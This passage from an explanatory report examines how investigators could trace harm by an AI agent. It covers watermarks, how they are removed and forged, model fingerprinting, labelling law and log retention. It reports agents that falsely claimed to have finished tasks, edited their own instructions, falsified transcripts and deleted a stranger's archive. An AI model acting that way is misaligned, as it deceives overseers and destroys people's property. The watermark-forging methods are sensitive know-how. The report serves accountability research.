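3. It signs the record with the company's private key and attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that the key belongs to the company.
4. If someone later edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed record, which refers back to the earlier one.

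A checking tool verifies each signature, looks up the authority that issued the certificate and recalculates the hash. If everything matches, the company's key signed this record for this file. This is much firmer evidence than a watermark in a short message, because there is no error rate to dispute. A forger would have to steal the company's key or trick an authority into issuing a certificate. The signature identifies the company that runs the tool but not the person who used it, and Anthropic puts no identifying information about users in its credentials.

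Content credentials are easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can destroy them. The company has therefore also put a SynthID watermark in the pixels of its images since May 2026 and in its audio since July. The watermark is more likely than credentials to survive a screenshot, but it holds less information.

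### Removing a watermark

Weakening a text watermark takes little skill. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17% in OpenAI's tests, according to Rijo's headline. Translating or rewording a text removes most of the signal. People sometimes remove it by accident, such as when they have one model draft a message and another shorten it.

Watermarks are more likely to survive paraphrasing in longer texts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* tested watermarked passages that people had thoroughly paraphrased. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. A watermark might therefore survive in a long report that someone has rewritten, but it is unlikely to survive in a short threatening note.

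*MarkSec* (2026) tested different attacks on different watermarks under the same conditions and found that no attack is best in every case. The ranking depends on the watermark, what the attacker knows and how good the text has to be afterwards. Counting only how often an attack removes the watermark can overstate how well it works, because some attacks also ruin the text. That damage matters less to a deployer who wants to hide, since a threat can still be understood in clumsy German.

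The European Broadcasting Union notes that internet users have built tools they claim can remove SynthID from images. A deployer may not need a removal tool. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not carry a reliable watermark if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out altogether.

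### Forging a watermark

Forged watermarks are a worse problem for attribution than removed ones. If a watermark is missing, investigators know to look for other evidence, such as a model's fingerprint, but a forged watermark points them to the wrong suspect. German police might spend months getting records from a US company whose model had nothing to do with the messages, while the company that hosted the agent deletes its logs on schedule.

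*RLSpoofer* (2026) groups the known forgeries into three types. The simplest is "piggyback" spoofing, in which an attacker changes a few words in text that carries a real watermark. Suppose an attacker replaces ten tokens in the 200-token example with a threat. Each replacement can also change whether the next token counts as green, because the green list depends on the token before it. Even if all 20 affected tokens fall back to the chance rate, the detector should still count about 86 green tokens, and z drops only from 6.5 to 5.9. The watermark is then misleading evidence that the model wrote the threat, although the attacker added it to a harmless letter.

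It is hard to prevent someone from inserting malicious text into a model's watermarked output without disturbing the watermark, since developers want watermarks to survive small edits. *DualGuard* (2025) shows a case in which the detector attributes an inserted malicious passage to an open Llama model. It proposes using two kinds of watermark signal so that a detector can also tell when someone has tampered with the text. Other researchers tie the watermark to the meaning of a passage. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes one version that is meant to survive rewording but break when the meaning changes.

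In a second type of attack, the forger writes a text and keeps adjusting it until the detector reports a watermark. This requires many queries to the detector, which is a good reason to limit access to it.

The third type requires no detector. An attacker collects many outputs from a watermarked model to learn the pattern. If one word follows another suspiciously often, it is probably green. Jovanović and colleagues used this method in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) to forge and remove leading watermarks for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80%. In *DITTO* (2025), the attacker trains their own model on the watermarked text. That model learns the watermark along with the style, and can then write fake news that a detector attributes to the imitated company.

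These results come mostly from academic watermarks on open models, so they don't show how easily someone could forge the ones in Claude or ChatGPT. A simpler trick, which would work on any of these watermarks, is to write a threat, have the model translate it and send the translation. Claude watermarks its translations because it chooses every word, so the watermark would be authentic. A detector would correctly indicate that Claude had processed the text, but no agent would have been involved. Anthropic accepts this limit and describes a match as a signal that is "not fully conclusive".

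If someone forges a company's watermark, the company can present records showing that its model never produced the text, but that evidence comes from the company itself.

### What the EU and China require

Until recently, developers could choose whether to mark their output. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark their output in a way machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

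The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out the details. It is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Images, audio, video and formatted documents need both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs neither. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defends this threshold on the grounds that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts. So the law doesn't require a watermark in the kind of message the woman probably received.

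China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content came into force almost a year earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. The biggest difference from the European rules is what the hidden label must contain.

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026; for older systems, 2 December 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
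| Hidden mark in files | Signed metadata and a watermark | Metadata; a watermark is encouraged |
| Hidden mark in plain text | A watermark above 200 tokens | None |
| Provider's name | Encouraged | Name or code required, with a number for the content |
| Name of the user or deployer | Not required | Not required |

In principle, the Chinese label is more useful to an investigator because it names the company and includes a number that the company may be able to look up. But the label is stored in the file's metadata, which a screenshot doesn't copy. The Measures forbid forging labels but don't require a cryptographic signature that would expose a forgery. A European watermark doesn't have to contain a name, but in practice it still points to a company because only that company's key can reveal it.

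Neither set of rules helps much when the deployer is in Singapore. The AI Act covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026), so the US company has to comply if it has European customers, but it may treat customers elsewhere differently. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU. Businesses that use its models through its API, as the Singapore firm does, get a watermark only if they switch it on, and a firm whose agent strays into other people's archives has no obvious reason to do so.

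Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, including to customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services. It says it does this because it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark to one region. So the woman's chances depend on which developer the firm picked, and they could get worse if Anthropic finds a way to restrict the watermark by region.

### Who can run the detector?

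Suppose the messages are long enough and carry a watermark. The woman still can't look for it herself, because the developer holds the key.

Access to checking tools is no longer much of a problem for images. Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's checking tool, though OpenAI designed it to find only signals associated with its own tools. According to the EBU, anyone can also ask Google's Gemini whether an image or video was made with AI. Anthropic offers a free tool that reads the credentials in files.

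For text, the European code lets companies restrict their detectors to verified experts, on the grounds that the results are less reliable and could mislead people. These experts include police, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for such organisations, and OpenAI decides on applications for access case by case. Google's *SynthID Detector*, a portal that also accepts text, opened to early testers with a waiting list for journalists and researchers.

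Private victims aren't on the list, so the woman would have to persuade the German police or a journalist to run the test for her. The code entitles the police to use the detectors for free, as often as they like. They can also download a signed result with the time and a hash of the text, which would help prove in court what they tested and when. A victim in Brazil would be worse off, since the code doesn't require companies to make detectors available outside the EU.

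The police would also have to guess which company's detector to use. If they tried ten, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one would wrongly attribute a human-written message to its company's AI. Companies that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signpost in the content showing which detector to use. That will save the police time, but it won't reduce the number of false matches unless the companies also require stronger evidence before declaring a match.

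The company running the test may have a conflict of interest, because the result could incriminate it. The company sets the detection threshold, and an outsider without the key can't tell a text that never had a watermark from one whose watermark the detector missed. Publishing the key would solve this but would let anyone forge the watermark perfectly. It would be better for a regulator or a court-appointed expert to run the detector in confidence. The code already partly provides for this, because companies must give market regulators access to their marking and detection systems on a reasoned request.

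### Actions carry no watermark

Of the traces that agents left in 2026, the posts on DseWiki would have suited a watermark best, because researchers could have pooled a lot of text. But the agents wrote them before the European duty began. The duty also covers only systems that a company puts on the market or into service in the EU, so it probably wouldn't apply to OpenAI's internal agents even now.

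Most of the other evidence could not carry a watermark. Hugging Face's log and the requests to the US Department of Education recorded agents' actions rather than their messages. A model writes its commands as text, but it can't choose the wording freely because a synonym would break the command. Anthropic explains that for this reason code generally has less of a watermark than prose, and that the watermark appears mainly in places like comments, where the wording is arbitrary. A web server receives a request for a particular address, without those comments.

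The deletion of the archive was such a request, and no detector will find a watermark in the storage company's record of it. If the police find one in the messages, they will have evidence about which model wrote to the woman, but they will still have to show that whoever sent the messages also deleted her photos.

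## Can fingerprinting show which model was used?

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights or answers that distinguishes it from other models. Unlike a watermark, it can exist without the developer adding anything. It might therefore help identify the model behind an unmarked message, or behind a deletion command that has no room for a watermark.

Researchers built most fingerprinting methods to catch people who copy models. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which a team released a model, Llama3-V, as its own work. The team withdrew it after outsiders compared its answers with those of an existing model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In such a case, the owner of the existing model knows which model to look for and has a suspect to test. The German police have some messages and a server log, but don't yet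 know whom to suspect.

### Comparing weights and activations

An investigator who has both models' files can compare their weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A method called REEF instead compares activations, the intermediate values a model computes while it reads. The investigator feeds the same texts to both models and records, for each model, which texts produce similar activations. If the pattern of similarities is much the same in both models, one probably derives from the other.

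Even with that much access, REEF has a detection rate of only 63% when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, according to *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from LeaFBench, a collection of 149 model instances that *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes. It includes models that have been fine-tuned (trained further on new material), merged with others or given different instructions. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that such methods, designed for text models, do much worse on models that also handle images.

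Police who seize a server running an open-weight model could fingerprint the model's weights. This won't help them identify a closed model, because its weights stay with the developer and the police would have to know which developer to ask before they could inspect them.

### Planting a secret in training

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before releasing a model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) trained 11 models to produce a particular text whenever a prompt contained a secret key. *EditMF* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) hides the fingerprint better by editing into the model a "fact" about a novel that doesn't exist. The developer can later ask a suspect model who the novel's protagonist is. One question is enough, because other models would be unlikely to give the same name.

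Accidental matches are extremely unlikely. *iSeal* (2025) uses keys of 32 hexadecimal characters, so the odds of two owners picking the same key are one in 16³², or about one in 3 × 10³⁸. This number covers only coincidence between keys, not a leaked key or a stranger running a modified copy of an open-weight model that still contains the secret, so an expert should not give it to a court as the method's error rate.

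Missed matches are a bigger problem. Planted question-and-answer pairs often don't survive fine-tuning or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) therefore spreads a statistical signal over all the model's answers on a chosen topic. Nasery and colleagues also found that a hostile host could defeat most of the ten planted fingerprinting schemes they examined while keeping the model useful.

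### Recognising a model from its ordinary answers

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In tests reported in *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2 named DeepMind.

LLMmap, which appeared in July 2024, sends a model eight questions. Its developers chose questions whose answers vary a lot between models but little when the same model runs with different settings. Asking about the size of the training data works well because the answer, though usually invented, tends to differ between models. A classifier then picks the closest match among 42 known model versions, and it was right more than 95% of the time.

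*Model Equality Testing* (October 2024) addresses a narrower question, whether a service runs the model it advertises. The tester collects many answers from the service and many from a reference copy of the model, and calculates whether both sets could plausibly come from the same source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test and LLMmap to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. The answers from one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed measurably from those of OpenAI's own service. But a difference doesn't reveal which model the reseller used, and quantisation alone can change a model's answers. Passing the test doesn't prove the models are the same either.

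*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (February 2025) tests whether one model descends from another. It measures how often the two models produce the same next word and compares that with the agreement between unrelated models. More than 90% of the family links it reported were real, and it found 80% of the links that existed.

These early results have held up badly in later tests. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested the methods on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. With false positives held to 1%, provenance testing found 19% of the related pairs and LLMmap found 10%. Much of the shortfall came from comparing models that received their questions in different formats. When every model got the same plain format, the best of the older methods reached 82%. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on 22 derived models, and the tool ranked the right parent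 first for only five. LLMmap's original test was easier because it used versions the tool already covered.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, found 88% of the related pairs. It looks for 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source model reliably picks a wrong answer that unrelated models seldom pick. It then asks the suspect model each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, for a total of 160 queries. In one example, a derived model chose the same answer as its source on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on ten.

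Stemma also had a 94% detection rate in a test that varied system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, along with other settings. But all the models were small by current standards, and nobody was trying to evade the test. Choosing the questions also requires the source model's internal scores for each option, so the developer of a closed model would have to help.

Many live services refuse off-topic questions. In tests reported in *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026), a filter for such questions stopped 133 of LLMmap's 144 fingerprinting attempts. The paper's method generates questions that suit the service, such as a question about pets for a pet-care assistant. It then gives each candidate model the first half of the assistant's answer and checks which model's completion is most similar to the rest. SetPrint adds small typing errors to its questions and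 compares how the answers change.

| Method | Test | Queries to the suspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues | Pick from 42 known versions | 8 | Over 95% correct |
| AdaptPrint, Li and colleagues | Pick from 27 candidates, under 18 system prompts | 6 | 81% correct; LLMmap 37% |
| Stemma, Zhang and colleagues | Detect related models in 770 pairs | 160 | 88% at 1% false positives; LLMmap 10% |
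| SetPrint, Han and colleagues | Match 149 model instances to 13 source models | 200 | 40% at 1% false positives; LLMmap 25% |

The results for Stemma and SetPrint come from different collections of models, so they don't show that one is twice as good as the other. LLMmap's results range from over 95% down to 10%, depending on the question and the test conditions.

### The wrong member of the family

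A fingerprinting method can work as its designers intended and still mislead the police. AdaptPrint traced two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to their parent model in eight of 12 trials. A copyright owner would count those eight matches as successes. But Meta publishes Llama's weights, so an investigator who followed the match to Meta would find a company that may have had no contact with whoever ran the modified model.

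Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, can make fingerprinting misleading. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) correctly identified the "teacher" of every distilled model they examined. This helps show who copied whom, but in a criminal investigation it could lead police to the teacher's developer when a different company built and hosted the model that did the harm.

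Some leading models already seem to carry another model's fingerprint. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that AI models asked to name the source of a text usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. They suggest distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a possible reason. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's way of working in a smaller coding model trained on records of Claude's work.

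### When nobody can question the agent

Except for comparing weights, the methods so far need a system that answers questions. If the agent still reads replies to its messages, the police could reply with questions. A few might be enough for a method like AdaptPrint, if the agent answers them and the firm hasn't switched models.

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests a live agent by asking it to copy awkward strings of characters exactly into a tool's input field. Models break text into tokens in different ways, so some garble a string that others copy correctly. When the tool rejects a garbled string, the agent tries to repair it. The error and the sequence of repairs together identify the model.

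With six candidate models, AgentTrace identified the correct one 65% of the time after one string, 93% after ten and 96% after fifty. Five of the models had instructions to pose as the sixth, GPT-4o. A classifier based on writing style was right only 30% of the time. But AgentTrace requires the tester to see what the agent sends to its tools and what errors come back, and the woman and her storage company can't see either for a stranger's agent.

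Investigators usually have only what the agent left behind. To identify the source of text, Ko and colleagues train a separate language model to imitate each of five model families, then check which one assigns the text the highest probability. On passages of 90 to 220 words, this identified the right family 99.7% of the time under familiar conditions. Accuracy fell to 84% with newer versions of the models, and to 74% when the subjects and instructions were also new.

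Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 texts and asked who wrote them. It named the right company for 98% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the eight other companies in the test, accuracy was at most 35%. The police could try this method on the woman's messages in minutes, but they should treat the answer as a tip, because a few lines of threatening German are very different from an English short story.

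A website can also try to recognise an agent by how it behaves. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and pauses of 14 models as they looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, then trained a classifier to tell the models apart. Its average F1 score was 0.75, about ten times what guessing would achieve. Missed and mistaken identifications both lower the F1 score, and a perfect score is 1. The 96% in the paper's summary is for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks.

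The classifier needs a fairly long visit. Its average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after a hundred. An agent that opened the woman's archive and deleted it might have needed only a dozen steps. The storage company would also have needed a tracker running on its pages, because an ordinary server log doesn't record scrolling or keystrokes.

A bigger obstacle is the harness, the software that connects a model to its browser and other tools. When the researchers trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it was about as accurate as guessing. Training on both restored most of the accuracy, but an investigator can't do that without knowing which harness the unknown agent used. *Agent trajectories as programs* found that some harnesses leave a nearly unmistakable pattern of their own in records of coding work. The police might therefore identify the firm's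 harness before they identify the model.

Fingerprinting can also fail when the classifier hasn't seen the model before. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to recognise when it was in the training data. When the researchers left it out, the classifier did worse than chance at detecting that it was new in three of the four sets of tasks. An investigator could easily get a confident match with the wrong model. For instance, the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would have been missing from any outsider's list of candidates.

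### What is a match worth?

Suppose the police consider 20 developers equally likely to have made the model that wrote the messages, so each has a prior probability of 5%. They test for the US company's model with a method that detects 95% of true matches and wrongly flags 1% of other models.

In 2,000 such investigations, the company's model would be the source in 100. The test would flag 95 of those and wrongly flag 19 of the other 1,900, so 95 of its 114 matches, or 83%, would be right. A match is a good reason to ask this company before the others, but it is far too weak to convict anyone by itself, since one match in six would be wrong. A prosecutor would be seriously mistaken to tell a court that a 1% false-positive rate means 99% certainty.

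The real methods do worse on derived models. With SetPrint's 40% detection rate, 68% of matches would be right, but with LLMmap's 10% rate in Zhang and colleagues' test, only 35% would be. A negative result from a weak test also does little to clear a company. If SetPrint found no match, the probability would drop only from 5% to about 3%.

The probability that the matched model was the source depends heavily on what the police already know. In the 95% example, a match multiplies the odds by 95, from 19 to 1 against to 5 to 1 in favour. If a payment record had already raised the probability to 50%, the same match would raise it to 99%. If a thousand models were equally likely to be the source, a match would raise it to only 9%. An expert should give the court the factor of 95, explain how the test produced it, and leave the judge to weigh the other evidence.

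Raising the probability from 5% to 99% on the fingerprint alone would require a false-positive rate of about one in 2,000. Current test collections are too small to demonstrate a rate that low. Stemma's had 672 unrelated pairs. Even if a method made no mistakes on that many independent pairs, its true error rate could be as high as one in 220, at the 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 independent pairs without a mistake.

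### Would a court accept it?

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. The Supreme Court set out the main considerations in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and how widely specialists accept it. Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has stated explicitly that the side presenting the expert must show that the evidence probably meets the rule's requirements, which include a reliable method reliably applied to the case.

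Fingerprinting has been well tested, and LLMmap appeared at a leading security conference. The error rate is much harder to establish. The published rates apply to particular models, prompts and harnesses, and none of the studies above measured one for short German messages from an unknown agent. The studies also use different questions, thresholds and test collections, so an expert has no common standard to follow. Acceptance among specialists is hard to argue when each new study reports that earlier methods fail. A defence lawyer could also quote Zhang and colleagues, who warn against using Stemma as the "sole basis for attribution".

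German courts have no equivalent of the *Daubert* hearing and usually appoint their own expert. They can reject a method altogether, as the Federal Court of Justice did in 1998 when it held that lie-detector tests were completely unsuitable as evidence in criminal trials. When an expert uses a method that isn't yet standard, the court has to explain the reasoning in its judgment well enough for a higher court to check it. This would be a problem for Desai and colleagues' approach, because the reasons the AI model gives for naming a company may not be what led it to that answer.

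An expert could make the evidence much stronger by testing the method on German messages of the same length as those in the case, written by many models, including close relatives of the suspected one. The expert would not know which model wrote which message. For the server log, the expert would also need the harness that was used, which only the firm in Singapore can identify.

If the messages match the US company's model, the police have a company to ask, but the fingerprint identifies only the model, which the company's other customers also use. Two firms that run the same model in the same harness and give it similar work could leave the same pattern. If the police find the Singapore firm another way, they can run its agent in its own harness and compare the results with what the woman received. A mismatch would count in the firm's favour, unless the firm had changed the model or its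 settings since the deletion. A match would support the case against the firm but would not rule out other customers with the same set-up.

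## What do logs record, who holds them and how long are they kept?

A log is a time-stamped record that a program writes automatically as it runs. Logs can connect the deletion of the woman's archive to a particular customer's account, which a watermark or fingerprint could not. But no single log covers every step from the firm's instructions to the missing photos, so the police have to combine several logs, held by companies that are in different countries and delete them on different schedules.

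### Who records what

The firm's agent software sends a prompt to the model, and the model returns a command as text. The software then carries out the command, often from a rented server, and the storage company's computer receives it. If the firm buys access to the model through a reseller, the prompts and answers also pass through the reseller.

| Record-holder | What it usually records | What it cannot see | Whose law reaches it |
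|---|---|---|---|
| Storage company | Times, network addresses, the files requested or deleted | Anything that happened before the request arrived | German and EU law |
| Cloud or network provider | Which customer used an address, when, and how much data it sent | The content of encrypted traffic; which model chose the commands | The law of its home country, and usually of the country where its servers are |
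| The firm, through its agent software | Instructions, commands, replies from websites, the agent's notes | Whatever nobody set the software to record | Singaporean law |
| Reseller, if any | Its customer's account, payments and number of calls; sometimes the text | What the agent did with the answers | The law of its home country, possibly a fourth |
| US company, as model host | Text in and out, times, the account that made the call | Whether a command worked; behind a reseller, who the real customer is | US law |

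The most useful evidence comes from matching two of these records. If the host's log contains a command to delete a particular album, and the storage company's log records that deletion two seconds later, the police have good evidence that the account that made the call also deleted the photos. The match is harder to find if the model wrote a script that the agent ran hours later, because the host's log would contain the script but no list of what it deleted.

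Cloud providers reassign addresses, so a log with the wrong time can lead the police to the previous customer. If the call came through a reseller, the host's log would name only the reseller's account, which thousands of firms might share. The police would then have to ask the reseller which firm made the call, and a reseller that keeps only monthly billing totals might not know.

### Can investigators trust the agent's own records?

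The firm's records could be the most detailed, but its agent may be able to rewrite them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers probe six agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent's instructions, long-term memory and daily logs in text files. The software is supposed to only add to the daily logs, but the agents had permission to modify any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

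Several agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not. One reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. An investigator should therefore treat an agent's summary of its work as a lead and check it against records the agent could not edit.

The model host may have such a record, because OpenClaw adds the instruction files to the model's input on every turn. A host that logs prompts therefore has a copy of the instructions as they stood at each call. If the firm had told its agent to clear out duplicate pictures and removed that instruction after the incident, the host's copy would still contain it for as long as the host kept the log.

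### How long do model hosts keep logs?

Hosts may keep logs for only a few weeks. To detect abuse, OpenAI by default logs all use of its API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models. These logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated checks, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days. According to terms quoted by IntuitionLabs, it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or "any third party from harm". The woman is a third party in this sense, but the exception helps her only if OpenAI, or whichever host is involved, learns of the harm while it still has the logs. Each host sets its own terms, so the police also have to find out which deadline applies.

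Logs kept for 30 days can expire before a breach is reported. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach after 83 days, and could still find it because the company had kept records of its own test and training runs. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under the default terms, the logs could have expired 53 days before anyone in Australia heard of the breach.

If the woman discovers the deletion after a three-week holiday, nine days are left. In that time the storage company has to find the right entries and the police have to work out which host to contact. A preservation request can stop the logs from being deleted, but only if it reaches the right company. Even an uncertain fingerprint match could therefore help early on, since it might be enough to get the logs saved while the police look for better evidence.

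The storage company's own log may disappear sooner. On Ubuntu, a common operating system for servers, the nginx web server keeps two weeks of logs by default.

Some customers' prompts never enter the host's logs. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can choose how long their data is kept, including zero retention on the API. Some features, such as those that continue an earlier conversation, have to store data to work, and OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. But if the firm in Singapore had zero retention and used none of those features, searching the US company's logs for a canary, a distinctive piece of text planted for the agent to read, would find nothing. The company might be able to confirm only that the firm was a customer and had used the model that day.

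A deployer may still have copies of the logs after the host deletes its own. OpenAI lets Enterprise and Edu customers export logs from their ChatGPT workspaces to their own security and legal-discovery tools. The firm's agent uses the API instead, so the firm would have to set up its own logging, and it may prefer not to have the evidence.

### What does the EU's AI Act require?

The AI Act's three main rules on logs apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its name, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, according to the text published by activeMind.legal. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out.

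These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

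Even then, the rules would probably not help the woman, because collecting product images is not a high-risk use. For high-risk uses, the six-month duty applies to the system's provider and deployer, and each has to keep only the logs it controls. If a recruitment tool calls another company's model, the duty probably doesn't cover the session logs on the model host's servers, which the host could still delete after 30 days.

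The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists broad purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It specifies a minimum only for remote biometric identification, where logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not expressly require a record of the prompt or the account.

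The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data that it needs to check whether they have complied with the Act, which could preserve logs in some cases. This power covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, but not an agent that a firm in Singapore built on a US company's model. The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply pass the logs to a victim seeking damages. But the company would still have the logs, and a court could ask for them.

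Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June 2026 the international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and a related European standard was open for comment. DIN, the German standards body, lists its edition as a project in *Artificial intelligence*, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. Without a common format, the police may have to reconcile five logs that use different names for the same event.

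### Making later changes detectable

The firm in Singapore controls its own logs and has a motive to edit them. A hash chain can make such edits detectable. Whenever the agent software adds an entry, it calculates a hash, or short code, from that entry and the previous entry's hash. The codes in this example are invented and shortened; SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters.

| Entry | Previous hash | New hash |
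|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:02: Agent opens the archive | None | 4f1 |
| 2. 14:03: Agent deletes 2,100 photos | 4f1 | a83 |
| 3. 14:05: Agent sends a message to the owner | a83 | 7d6 |

Suppose the firm later changes "deletes" to "views" in entry 2. That entry's hash changes from a83 to, say, 09c. Entry 3 still contains a83, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

But the firm can also recalculate entry 3 in a fraction of a second, which makes the chain consistent again but gives it a new final code, such as 52b. The edit is detectable only if someone outside the firm, such as a customer, a regulator or a time-stamping service, has kept the original final code, 7d6. One such service, Surety, began printing its codes in the *New York Times* in 1995 so that nobody could change them afterwards. An outside copy is also needed to detect the removal of entry 3, since the first two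 entries form a valid chain by themselves.

A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents falsified parts of their transcripts. If an agent does this before the software calculates the hash, the chain will preserve the false version. A chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. The best check for a missing entry is a log kept by someone else. For example, if the storage company recorded a deletion at 14:03 and the firm's log has no entry at that time, the firm needs to explain the discrepancy.

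### The case for deleting logs

Victims often discover the harm late and don't know whom to ask, so they need companies to keep logs. Because companies that might be liable usually hold the evidence, a short retention period can protect a careless deployer. It can also hurt an innocent deployer, which may need its logs to show that its agent was doing something else at the time.

There are good reasons to delete logs too. People give AI models their medical histories, legal problems and business secrets, and nearly all of these sessions harm nobody. A thief could steal any stored copy, or an opponent in court could demand it. The woman has reasons to want the log kept and reasons to want it deleted, because it could identify the firm but may also contain her private photos.

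European data-protection law generally favours deletion. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than their purpose for using it requires. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies store everyone's connection data for six months to two years, partly because it covered people with no link to any crime. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise.

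A company can refuse to erase personal data that it needs for a legal claim, but only if it knows that a claim is likely. A court can also order a company to keep data. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this undermined its users' privacy. The duty to keep new output ended that September. The order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI did not store their output.

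A sensible compromise would be to delete most of the text after 30 days but keep for six months the account, the times and the outside addresses the agent contacted. These records would be enough to find the firm in Singapore if its agent's commands named the German storage company. They would still reveal a lot about customers, since a list of websites can expose an illness or a planned takeover. Software that uses hash chains can still delete the text if it stores the text separately and chains only the hashes, because erasing the text then leaves the chain intact.

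### When several agents prompted one another

Suppose every company kept all its logs, and they showed that three agents were involved. The firm's agent asked a search company's agent to find more product images. The search agent suggested the woman's archive and wrongly described it as the firm's old picture store. A third agent, which the firm had told to tidy up its storage, then deleted the archive. The logs would show who sent each message and when, but not how much each message contributed to the deletion.

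Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a measure of each party's causal contribution:

κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had the party's decisions been removed).

Investigators could estimate κ by replaying the events. If the archive disappears in 80 of 100 faithful replays but in only 20 of 100 without the false description, κ for the search company is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it disappears in 30 of 100 replays without the order to tidy up, κ for the firm is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. These values are not percentages of blame. They add up to 1.1, more than the 0.8 rate of harm in the faithful replays, because the harm usually needed both mistakes.

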